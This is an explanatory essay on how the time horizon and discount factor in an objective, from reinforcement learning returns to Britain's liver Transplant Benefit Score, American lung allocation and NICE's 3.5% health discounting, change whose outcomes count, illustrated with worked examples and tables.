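# How the choice of time horizon in an objective decides whom an AI system serves

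## What a time horizon is and how it weighs people differently

A time horizon is the stretch of future over which a decision system counts the consequences of its choices. Every system that adds up outcomes has one, whether it ranks patients for a transplant, picks moves in a game or composes an answer, because it has to stop counting at some point or give later outcomes less and less weight. Designers often choose the horizon on technical grounds, such as how much data they have or how stable the training is, but people's gains and losses fall at different times, so the choice also affects whose outcomes count. For example, Britain's score for allocating donor livers predicts survival over five years only. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute a disadvantage for younger patients to that cap,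 because their extra years of life come mostly after the five years.

### Cut-offs and discount factors

An objective is the quantity that designers build, train or score a system to maximize. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what its actions bring about. The reward is a single number that arrives at each time step, and the objective is built from these rewards. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, to raise the return, which is the future rewards combined into one number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, covers the two common ways of combining them.

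The simpler way is to add the rewards up to a final step T. Writing R(k) for the reward at step k:

Return truncated at T = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)

A truncated sum counts outcomes up to step T in full and leaves out later ones. Sutton and Barto use this sum for tasks with a natural end, such as plays of a game, where truncation does no harm because no reward follows the last move. But cutting off a process that continues after T means assuming that the state at T is worth nothing to anybody. A designer who doubts this can add a terminal value, a number assigned to the state at T that stands in for all later outcomes.

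The other way needs no cut-off. Each further step of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

Return discounted by γ = γR(1) + γ²R(2) + γ³R(3) + …

(Sutton and Barto give the next reward its full weight and start discounting from the second, which divides every total by γ but doesn't change any ranking. They also call γ the "discount rate", a term that means something else in economics.) One advantage of discounting is that it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it also gives some standard methods for computing a policy a strong guarantee of convergence. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity. In Sutton and Barto's version, it adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. This is the same total as counting ten rewards in full and ignoring the rest, which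 is why 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon.

Economists start from a discount rate r, the yearly percentage by which they mark down later outcomes. They divide a benefit t years away by (1+r)ᵗ to get its present value, a formula Freeman and Groom (2026) set out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, their advice to the British Treasury. The yearly factor is therefore 1/(1+r). HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) lists this factor as 0.9662 for a rate of 3.5% and 0.9852 for 1.5%, the Treasury's rate for effects on health. At a constant 3.5%, the effective horizon is about 30 years and a benefit loses half its weight in about 20.

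Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that present value and return are nearly the same thing. Rawat also distinguishes reward from utility. A reward is a number that someone specifies from outside, whereas utility in economics belongs to people's preferences, and the analyst has to infer it from their choices. A high return shows that a system did well by the numbers its designers wrote down, but not that anyone is better off.

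The horizon implied by a value of γ also depends on how long each step is. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 worked in steps of 0.133 seconds, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) translates its discount factor of 0.9993 into a horizon of 180 seconds. If each step were a year, the same factor would give an effective horizon of about 1,400 years.

With a discount factor γ, an outcome's weight halves for every ln 2/(−ln γ) steps of delay, a period called the half-life. The share of the total weight beyond step T is γᵀ.

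| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight beyond step 10 | Weight beyond step 100 | Weight beyond step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The effective horizon is a loose measure, since more than a third of the weight lies past it. Theorists often prefer a stricter one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both use the smallest number of steps after which no more than a chosen small share of the weight is left. For a share of 1%, this is 44, 459 and 4,603 steps for the three factors in the table. For a share of one half, it is the half-life, rounded up to a whole step.

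On any of these measures, a discount factor is a soft cut-off. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) calls it "an illusion" that discounting spares the designer an arbitrary choice of end date, because rewards within a limited span dominate the sum, and for every such span some task needs a longer one.

### Two people and one objective

Suppose a system must choose between two options. Option X gives person A 10 units of benefit at step 1. Option Y gives person B 1 unit at each of steps 1 to 30. The units are alike, and the system forecasts both sets of benefits perfectly. Its objective is the discounted sum of all benefits, whoever gets them.

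With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, X is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and Y is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁰ ≈ 8.6, so A gets the benefit. With γ = 0.95, X is worth 9.5 and Y is worth 14.9, so B gets it. The choice switches from A to B at γ ≈ 0.905. Truncation has the same effect, but more abruptly. Without discounting, a cut-off at step 9 favours A by 10 units to 9, a cut-off at step 10 produces a tie, and a cut-off at step 11 favours B by 11 units to 10.

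No term in this objective names A or B, and it is impartial in the sense that swapping their names would change nothing. But it still implies a weight for each person. At γ = 0.9, each unit that A would receive counts for 0.90, while B's thirty units count for a total of 8.6, or 0.29 each. A designer would get the same comparison by dropping the discounting and writing "B's benefits count for about a third of A's" into the objective. I suspect few designers would write that line, but the discount factor weights B's benefits this way without it.

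The effect depends on people receiving their benefits at different times. If A and B had been due the same pattern of benefits over time, any discount factor would have shrunk both totals by the same proportion, and the horizon would not have affected the choice between them. Lengthening the horizon can also move the choice first one way and then back. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². The agent takes that branch at middling values of γ but refuses it at very low values, where the gain hardly counts, and at values near 1, where the loss nearly cancels the gain. If the 50 went to one person and the loss fell on another, only an agent with a middling horizon would benefit the first person at the second's expense.

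Removing discounting does not settle the choice between A and B either. A common replacement is the average reward per step over an endless run. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that an isolated, finite harm can vanish in such an average, and so can a finite benefit. A's 10 units and B's 30 both average to zero, so the objective is indifferent between the two options.

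### Why designers choose short horizons

The usual reasons are of quite different kinds.

- Missing data: the patient groups behind PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) explain that the liver score uses a five-year follow-up because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began.
- Uncertainty: the future may not arrive as forecast, and one can read γ as the probability that the process continues for another step, with 1−γ the chance that it ends and nothing later counts.
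- Tractable computation: distant rewards add error and variance to learning, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes, and a lower γ reduces both.
- Growing wealth: if people will be richer later, an extra pound will do less for them then than it does now.
- Pure time preference: a benefit may count for less only because it comes later, apart from risk or growing wealth.

The Treasury's 3.5% is the sum of three such parts: 2 percentage points for growing wealth, 1 for the risk of catastrophe and 0.5 for pure time preference. The last is the most disputed. Freeman and Groom report that it would be zero under some views of welfare, though they would keep it at 0.5%.

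The reason for choosing a discount factor matters. In the example of A and B, γ = 0.9 may reflect a real one-in-ten chance at every step that everything stops. B then has only a 4% chance of receiving the thirtieth unit, and choosing A's option is sound forecasting. But a designer may instead have chosen 0.9 to make training more stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that lowering the discount factor generally makes deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) more stable, even where the objective includes no discounting. In that case, B loses for a reason unrelated to B's prospects or to anyone's view of what later benefits are worth. Similarly, missing data can explain why a designer stopped counting at year five, but it is no reason to think that year six is worthless to the person who lives it.

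### Whose outcomes, over what time, measured by whom

A designer chooses an objective's time horizon, whose outcomes it counts, and who measures them. Each of these choices can favour some people over others, and it is easy to blame the horizon for the effects of the other two.

Health economics separates these decisions unusually clearly. Its common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or a longer time in worse health. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the time a person spends in each state of health by a number for the quality of life in that state, so two years at a quality of 0.5 make one QALY. NICE, which assesses whether treatments offer the National Health Service value for money, puts the three decisions in separate rows of a table of standard methods in its 2026 manual. The outcomes that count are all health effects on patients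 and, where relevant, carers. The time horizon must be long enough to reflect all important differences between the treatments. Patients or carers report the quality of life, and a representative sample of the British public supplies the values. Another row gives an additional QALY the same weight whoever receives it, with some exceptions, and another discounts health effects at 3.5% a year. These last two rules are consistent, but A and B show how discounting can favour particular people even when the equal-weight rule is followed exactly.

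Baum (2020) makes a comparable division for AI systems meant to follow society's aggregate ethical views. Their designers have to decide on standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them into one). Time is not a separate category and would presumably fall under aggregation, where a discount factor is easy to overlook because it applies to dates rather than people.

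The same unwelcome result can come from any of the three. With γ at 0.95, B's option, Y, should win by 14.9 to 9.5. If the designer leaves B out of the objective, Y is worth nothing and A's option wins, whatever the horizon. If the objective includes B but whoever measures the outcomes records each of B's units as half a unit, Y comes to 7.5 and A's option wins again. A longer horizon would then appear to fix the problem, since at γ = 0.98 even the halved units add up to 11.1 against A's 9.8, but the error would still be in the measurement. A choice that flips when the horizon changes is evidence that the horizon matters, but not proof that the horizon was set wrongly.

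In some cases the categories overlap. A person whose gains all come after the cut-off has no more influence on the choice than a person the designer left out, and the difference appears only when someone moves the cut-off. The test for each of the following cases, from organ allocation to the training of AI agents, is to vary each of the three decisions in turn, holding the other two fixed, and see which ones change who gains.

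## Two organ allocation scores, in Britain and the United States

Donor livers are scarce, so offering one to a patient means passing over others. On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for allocating livers. A need-based scheme gives each liver to the sickest patient, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low, although the sickest may not live as long afterwards. A utility-based scheme gives it to the patient likely to live longest with it, but more of the sickest then die waiting. A benefit-based scheme gives it to the patient who would gain the most extra days of life from the transplant. This is a compromise between the other two, and the hardest to measure.

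Britain has allocated livers from deceased donors by benefit since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current rule book, traces the choice to a working group that started in November 2013. The group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The score that puts these aims into practice adds a five-year limit that neither aim includes.

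### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

A liver from a donor who died of brain injury goes first to a few groups outside the score, among them people whose liver has suddenly failed and some children. Most of the remaining offers go to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. For each of these patients whose blood group and weight fit the donor's, the algorithm takes 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and 6 about the donor. From these it makes two predictions and subtracts one from the other:

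Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive within five years with this liver − expected days alive within five years without a transplant

Expected days are an average over what might happen. Five years contain 1,826 days, so a patient with an even chance of dying at once or living the whole five years has 913 expected days. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the doctors decline it, the liver goes to the next in line. (The British Liver Trust words the score as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years, but the published scores are in days.)

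The predictions are based on the records of earlier patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, describes the two statistical models, which estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of death. The first version of the waiting-list model used the records of 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. The transplant model used the records of 3,484 people who received a liver in the same years. For anyone who survived on the list for more than five years, the statisticians included only the first five years of follow-up.

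### What the cap does to younger patients

A 2024 modelling study calculated patients' scores and compared people aged 60 and over with those aged 25 to 49. It combined synthetic data with the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these people, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the list.

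| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive within five years with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Days alive within five years without one | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The scores differ slightly from the first row minus the second because all of these are medians.)

The two age groups were equally ill by the usual measures. Both had a median of 56 on UKELD, the British index of liver disease severity that the old regional system used. Yet the older patients' typical allocation score was nearly twice as high.

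Almost all of that difference comes from the second row, the prediction without a transplant. Younger patients are more likely to survive without one, which lowers their score. With a transplant, the two groups are only 26 days apart, because most recipients of any age live through most of the five years. A 35-year-old may have decades left after that and a 65-year-old perhaps one or two, but the score doesn't count that time.

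The cap also limits how high a younger patient can score. Even if a transplant guaranteed that the typical younger patient would survive the next five years, the score would be 1,826 − 861 = 965, still far below the older group's median. Better surgery or aftercare therefore could not raise that patient's score above the typical older patient's.

Narayanan and colleagues also conclude from the cap that the score mostly measures need. Expected survival with a transplant comes to about four and a half years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the ranking. Yet the scheme's main advertised advantage over its predecessor was that it took survival after the transplant into account.

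Younger patients can still be offered a liver later. As their disease gets worse, their predicted survival without a transplant falls and their score rises, so the main effect of the cap is that they wait longer and are sicker when an offer comes. In the Edinburgh study, some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent disease. The liver programmes used for comparison, in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries, did not prioritize by age.

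### The ranking with a longer horizon

Working out how far the horizon would have to move to change the ranking requires assumptions about later survival, because the published predictions stop at five years. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast for real patients.

This example compares typical patients from each age group, using the study's predictions for the first five years. Suppose that 85% of patients in both groups are alive at year five if they get the liver. After that, the younger recipients die at a steady rate of 2% a year and the older ones at 7%. Without a transplant, suppose that 17% of the younger patients and none of the older ones are alive at year five, and that the survivors die at a rate of 35% a year.

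| Horizon | Older patient's score | Younger patient's score | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,340 | 710 | Older |
| 10 years | 2,650 | 2,040 | Older |
| 15 years | 3,570 | 3,350 | Older |
| 20 years | 4,220 | 4,560 | Younger |

The younger patient overtakes the older one when the horizon reaches about 17 years. Doubling the horizon to ten years barely changes the gap, so the cap is only part of the problem. The older patient starts more than 600 days ahead because they are closer to death, and the younger patient's advantage builds slowly, as older recipients die and younger ones don't. For the order to change at ten years, about three in ten of the surviving older recipients would have to die each year after year five.

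The designers could instead keep the five-year cut-off and add a terminal value, crediting each person alive at year five with the average number of years that people like them still have to live. On the same assumptions, the younger patient would come first if that average were more than about 2.6 years higher for younger recipients than for older ones, which is a small difference for two people some 25 years apart in age. So a ten-year cap and a count of whole lifetimes would give this liver to different people, although both sound like ways of correcting the five-year cap.

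Counting whole lifetimes would also harm some patients, because a score that kept giving priority to people with decades ahead of them would let many older patients die. The typical older patient in the study has less than nine months to live without a transplant, while the typical younger patient has more than two years and might live to receive a later liver.

The score does not account for this last possibility. It compares having this liver now with having no transplant within five years, yet about 70% of the people who join the list receive a liver within two years. A patient who can safely wait and does not get this liver will often get another. A score that allowed for later offers would probably give still more priority to patients who cannot wait, and the models predict that, of two equally ill patients, the older is less able to wait. I don't think the Edinburgh figures show that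 every liver given to an older patient went to the wrong person.

### Why the score stops at five years

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected to the cap through official channels. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's argument that a younger person who dies loses more years of life than an older person does. The developers kept the cap because they lacked longer-term data.

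That reason has weakened for the half of the score that uses the transplant model. When statisticians drew data in April 2021 to update that model, the earliest transplants in the data were 15 years old. In April 2025 PSC Support and six other patient organizations asked for more emphasis on the years gained beyond year five, now that more data exist.

More time won't fix the shortage of data for the other half, which predicts survival without a transplant. The statisticians need data on people who go without one, and few people stay on the list for long. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports that only 5% to 10% of those who joined the list were still waiting two years later. Most of the rest had received a liver, died or become too ill for surgery. The 2021 methods paper reports a lack of real data beyond two years.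 The statisticians filled the gap with a simulated survival curve, based on other registries and on what seemed clinically plausible.

The designers of the existing five-year score were therefore willing to extrapolate from year two to year five, more than half of its span, which weakens missing data as a defence of the cap. Missing data also matters less after year five. In the illustration above, moving the horizon from 5 years to 20 adds about 4,000 expected days to the younger patient's prediction with a transplant and fewer than 200 to the prediction without one. Even if the second figure were wrong by half, the ranking at 20 years would stay the same.

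### Is it the horizon or the forecast?

The Edinburgh patients were equally ill on UKELD, but the model forecast that the younger ones would live three times as long without a transplant as the older ones. If it had given both groups the older patients' 263 days, with the five-year cap unchanged, the younger patients' score would have risen from about 710 to 1,310, close to the older patients' 1,336. Whether the model's forecast for the younger patients is right therefore matters at least as much as the cap.

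Some of it is plausible, because younger bodies generally withstand illness better and UKELD, a formula based on a few blood markers, doesn't include age. But the waiting-list records have a known bias. Surgeons used to give livers mainly to the patients in greatest need, so people tended to leave the list just when they were most likely to die. A model that treats them as ordinary survivors up to that day makes waiting look safer than it is.

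The original model corrected for this by giving extra weight to patients who resembled those who had left. The statisticians left out these weights when they selected the factors for the updated models. The bias would especially hurt younger patients if surgeons had been quicker to give them transplants when they got worse, since this would make them appear more resilient than they were. The Edinburgh researchers say that the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of the predictions, but they didn't measure how much of the age gap each one causes.

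The first version of the score had a serious forecasting error. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without cancer, and for most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score. The five-year horizon did not cause this problem. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the survival estimates in October 2022 to correct the error and left the horizon unchanged.

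The score also ignores quality of life, unlike the QALY, so it counts a day spent too ill to work the same as a day in good health after a transplant. PSC Support's submission includes the account of a patient who waited more than three years, became unable to work in the second year, and received a liver at 39. The score records no loss from that wait because the patient was alive throughout. This omission especially affects younger patients, who are the most likely to survive a long wait, and a longer time horizon would not correct it.

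### Results on the waiting list

The strongest evidence for the scheme is the fall in deaths on the waiting list during its first two years, reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Survival from the day of listing also improved, and survival after the transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh researchers, who are critical of the age effect, also report that death rates became equal across the age range as livers moved from younger to older patients. On that evidence, the older patients' greater urgency was at least partly real.

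Later figures are less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. According to the ninety-month review, this fell to 6% for people who joined in the scheme's first year, rose to 12% in the first year of the pandemic and has since been 8% or 9%. Before the scheme, between 65% and 71% received a liver within a year. That share rose to 74% at first, but fell to 61% for people who joined in 2023/24.

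It is hard to say how much of this is due to the score. Britain also replaced regional offering of organs with a single national list on the day the score came into use. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, or simply a better estimate of need, explains the lives saved. Neither explanation depends on counting survival up to five years after the transplant.

In the harshest account of the age effect, a liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score over three financial years, and that another 285 had received one by other routes. The specialist's claim was therefore too strong. But the agency did not say how many younger people were waiting, and that number is needed to judge whether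 their chances were fair.

The other routes soften the effect of the cap. Transplant centres choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. Surgeons in the UK carried out 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first ninety months, but only 2,389 of the livers went to patients selected by name using the score. The second figure excludes a few months of the pandemic.

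### The review of 2025

The cap appears to still be in place. The rule book that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, and its list of changes covers only the number of livers a centre may accept at once and the criteria for splitting a liver between two people. The ninety-month review records the new estimates of October 2022 and the removal in May 2023 of one factor, whether the patient is in hospital, but it mentions no change to the horizon.

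A formal review of the scheme, which reported in 2025, may lead to a larger change. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft from September of that year, describes several of the review's recommendations. These include basing the score on need, with measures of illness beyond UKELD and possibly quality of life, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in early adulthood. It reports that the review links these patients' long waits to the weight the score gives to age.

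These proposals would help younger patients without lengthening the horizon. A score based only on need would ignore survival after the transplant, so a 30-year-old would get no credit for the decades ahead. But it would also stop penalizing that patient for being likely to survive the wait, as long as it scored equally ill people the same. If the forecast was the main source of the age gap, this is a more direct remedy than a ten-year cap.

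Putting the proposals into practice has been slow. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) listed the effects of the recommendations as work under way. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's public web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the score as the method for matching livers.

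### A longer horizon for American lungs

American lung allocation has gone through the change that the British patient groups asked for, a longer count of survival after the transplant. From 2005 the United States ranked candidates by the Lung Allocation Score, which looked one year ahead. Before a final rescaling to a range of 0 to 100, the formula was:

Raw score = expected days alive in the first year after a transplant − 2 × expected days alive in the next year without one

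The factor of 2 gave urgency more weight than survival after the transplant. The one-year limit had a similar effect because most recipients live through the first year, so their predicted survival over that year differs little.

In March 2023 the Composite Allocation Score replaced the Lung Allocation Score in the United States. The new score measures survival over five years after the transplant but still measures urgency over one year. The shorter period for urgency avoids the British problem of predicting five years of survival on the waiting list for people who rarely wait that long. Each part is worth up to 25 points out of 100.

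The longer measure can reverse a ranking, as an example with assumed scores shows. Suppose one candidate is between 35 and 49, and the other is over 65 and sicker.

| Survival measure | Aged 35 to 49, milder illness | Over 65, sicker | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.02 | 1.07 | Older |
| Five years | 0.90 | 0.89 | Younger |

Both scores fall when the measure changes, but the older candidate's falls by 0.18 and the younger one's by only 0.12, which turns the younger candidate's deficit of 0.05 into a lead of 0.01. A slightly sicker older candidate would still come first. In the British illustration, a five-year horizon left the younger patient far behind, whereas here it puts the younger candidate just ahead. The same horizon can favour either age group, depending on how urgency enters the score and how quickly the two groups' survival diverges after the operation.

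A longer horizon also does not always favour the youngest. Recipients aged 12 to 17 have lower five-year survival than younger adults, so a score based only on five-year survival would tend to rank them behind people in their thirties. The Composite Allocation Score addresses this separately by giving up to 20 points to candidates who joined the list before they turned 18. Those points are based on a decision about whose outcomes should weigh more, and they would have the same effect at any horizon.

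Since the change, lung transplants have become more frequent and deaths on the waiting list have fallen. These improvements can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone, because the same reform also ended the double weight on urgency, added the points for children and teenagers, and gave points to candidates who are hard to match because of their blood group, height or immune system. It also replaced fixed geographical boundaries with a sliding scale for distance. It is not yet known whether the five-year measure leads to longer lives after the transplant, because the first recipients under the new score will not reach five years after their transplants until March 2028.

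## Discounting future health in British drug and vaccine decisions

The British liver score counts five years in full and nothing afterwards. NICE has no such cap when it appraises a drug, but it discounts future years at 3.5% a year. If a drug saves a child from cancer, NICE counts every year of life the child gains, though a year in full health 40 years from now counts for about a quarter as much as one today.

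The NHS in England has to fund the drugs that NICE recommends, so the rate at which NICE discounts future health affects which patients get treated. The rate matters most to people who are not ill yet and to people, many of them children, whose treatment costs a lot now and benefits them over decades.

### From a treatment to a cost per QALY

An appraisal starts with a model of costs and health, which the manufacturer submits and an independent academic group examines. The model follows two imaginary groups of patients, one with the new treatment and one with the care the NHS already offers. It estimates what each group costs and how many QALYs it has in every future year. The analysts divide each figure by 1.035 for every year of delay, add up the results and compare the groups:

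Cost per QALY = (discounted cost with the treatment − discounted cost without it) ÷ (discounted QALYs with the treatment − discounted QALYs without it)

A committee then compares the result with a threshold. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) describes how this comparison became more formal. Before 2004, committees used their own judgement of what was good value. From 2004, under NICE's manual, a treatment should normally cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The manual listed the permitted reasons for going above £20,000 and required a stronger case above £30,000. In theory, paying for a new drug above the threshold takes more health from other NHS patients than it gives to the drug's users. Rejecting the drug can therefore be better for health overall, though the patients who would lose out from its approval seldom find out.

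NICE applies the same discount rate to costs and QALYs, so the rate cancels out when both occur at the same time. A drug that costs £25,000 a year and gives its user one QALY a year costs £25,000 per QALY at any rate. Suppose a one-off cure costs £1 million and gives the patient 60 years in full health. It is cheaper than 60 years of the drug, which would cost £1.5 million, and without discounting it costs about £16,700 per QALY. At 1.5% that rises to £25,400, and at 3.5% to £40,100, well over the threshold. There is a reason for the difference, since the NHS can't use the £1 million for anyone else in the meantime. But discounting still puts patients who need a one-off cure at a disadvantage compared with those on a lifelong drug, whose cost per QALY it leaves unchanged.

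### Sixty added years against ten

The table compares two hypothetical treatments that the NHS pays for once, at the start. One gives a child 60 more years in full health, and the other gives an older adult 10. The prices are the most the NHS could pay at £30,000 per QALY.

| Discount rate | Child's QALYs | Older adult's QALYs | Ratio | Top price, child | Top price, older adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
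| None | 60.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | £1,800,000 | £300,000 |
| 1.5% | 39.4 | 9.2 | 4.3 | £1,180,000 | £277,000 |
| 3.5% | 24.9 | 8.3 | 3.0 | £748,000 | £249,000 |

Discounting at 3.5% removes 58% of the child's benefit and 17% of the older adult's. The child's treatment is still worth three times as much, but the higher rate lowers the price the NHS will pay. If the company won't sell the child's treatment for less than £1 million, the child gets it at a discount rate of 1.5% but not at 3.5%.

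### The bone cancer drug that changed the rule

Osteosarcoma is a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. Doctors give the drug mifamurtide alongside chemotherapy after surgery. In its main trial, 78% of the patients who received it were alive after six years, compared with 70% of those who had chemotherapy alone. Most of the additional survivors were young enough to have perhaps 60 years ahead.

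If all eight lived those 60 years in full health, the gain per patient treated would be about 2.0 QALYs at a discount rate of 3.5% and 3.2 at 1.5%. Lowering the rate for health but not for costs would therefore cut the cost per QALY by 37%, for example from £50,000 to under £32,000.

NICE at first rejected mifamurtide. In 2011 its board decided that committees could discount health at 1.5%, while keeping costs at 3.5%, if a treatment substantially restored health and the effect lasted for a very long time, normally at least 30 years. NICE recommended the drug later that year. The 2013 edition of its manual kept the exception but applied the 1.5% rate to costs as well.

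NICE rarely grants the lower discount rate of 1.5%. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* (2026) covers appraisals from January 2007 to March 2026 and finds 14 whose final guidance mentioned the rate. Only four met the criteria, which require a large improvement in the length and quality of life, a return to full or nearly full health, and lasting benefits. Those four were mostly for treatments for children or extremely rare diseases, with strong evidence of long-term benefit. Companies that expect a refusal have little reason to ask for the lower rate, so the criteria probably exclude more treatments than the ten that failed.

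The requirement of nearly full health has the uncomfortable side effect of counting a disability twice, first through the lower quality of life and again through the higher discount rate. Suppose one treatment gives a child 60 years at a quality of 0.95, and another gives a different child 60 years at 0.6 because a serious disability remains. Both children would otherwise die. Undiscounted, the first treatment is worth about 1.6 times as much as the second. If the first qualifies for the 1.5% discount rate and the second stays at 3.5%, they are worth 37.4 and 15.0 QALYs, and the ratio rises to about 2.5.

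### Preventing a cancer and curing one

A separate body, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, assesses vaccines, and it also discounts costs and health at 3.5%. British schools offer children of 12 and 13 a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Most of those cancers would appear much later in life. If vaccinating a girl of 12 averts a cancer at 50, the benefit begins 38 years after the NHS has paid. The benefit keeps 57% of its weight at a discount rate of 1.5%, and 27% at 3.5%.

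By comparison, a drug might cure the same cancer in a woman who is 50 today. In this example, the vaccine and the drug each give one woman 25 more years in full health.

| Discount rate | QALYs from curing the woman of 50 | QALYs from protecting the girl of 12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5% | 20.7 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.5% | 16.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

At 3.5%, the NHS could pay nearly four times as much to cure this cancer as to prevent it. The amount for prevention has to cover vaccinating all the girls needed to avert one cancer, although the NHS also saves the later cost of treatment. Either way, a woman who would have cancer at 50 gains 25 years, but the vaccinated woman would have fallen ill decades later than the woman who is cured.

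So how much discounting reduces a young person's benefit depends on when that benefit starts. A girl of 12 who has osteosarcoma today and survives it starts to benefit almost at once, and the 60 years she gains count for 24.9 at 3.5%. The 25 years gained by her healthy classmate, whose cancer lies 38 years off, count for 4.5, which is less than half as much per year gained. NICE's exception could not help the classmate even if it covered vaccines, because it requires a treatment to restore health and she is already healthy.

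In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion that the York Health Economics Consortium published in November 2026, Stuart Mealing draws on his experience on NICE's rare disease committee to say that the discount rate determines whether a benefit 20 years away gets proper weight or practically disappears on paper. This slightly overstates the effect at 20 years, since a benefit discounted at 3.5% still keeps half its weight, but it fits the 38-year wait in the HPV example better. Even with that wait, the programme for girls, which has run since 2008, passed the usual value-for-money test at 3.5% because the vaccine prevents a lot of illness for its price. The rate can change the decision in closer cases, such as a more expensive vaccine or a group with less to gain.

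### Where the counting stops

The cost per QALY of one melanoma drug fell by 57%, from $87,333 to $37,367, when analysts extended the horizon from 5 years to 20. Truncating the horizon can affect the figure much more than the discount rate does. For a one-off treatment whose benefit runs evenly for 20 years, moving the rate from 3.5% to 1.5% would cut the cost per QALY by only 17%.

A short horizon makes such a drug look expensive because most of the spending comes early, while survivors keep benefiting after the horizon ends. But the 20-year figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because trials seldom follow patients for that long. Much of the later benefit therefore depends on a model's assumption about how long the drug's advantage lasts, and the company that submits the model gains from an optimistic assumption. A five-year cut-off guards against that optimism but disadvantages the patients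 who do live longer.

In appraisals of treatments for very rare diseases, the horizon has ranged from 35 to 125 years. The longest horizons cover a patient's whole life, since nobody lives for 125 years after treatment. If a treatment gives a baby 80 years of life, a 35-year horizon leaves out 56% of the undiscounted benefit, 42% of the benefit discounted at 1.5% a year, and 25% at 3.5%. The percentage is smaller at the higher rate only because discounting has already removed most of the value of the later years. Lowering the rate but keeping the 35-year horizon therefore restores only part of the baby's lost benefit.

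Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited present-value calculations for public projects to 125 years. The discount rate also falls in steps, from 3.5% to 3.0% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. At those rates, a benefit in year 125 keeps just under 3% of its weight, so the cut-off removes little weight from any one person's benefits, but it does so for everyone born after that year.

### One rate for costs and health, or two

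NICE discounts future health at 3.5% a year, while the Treasury uses 1.5%. The difference stems from an old dispute among economists over whether health and money should be discounted at the same rate.

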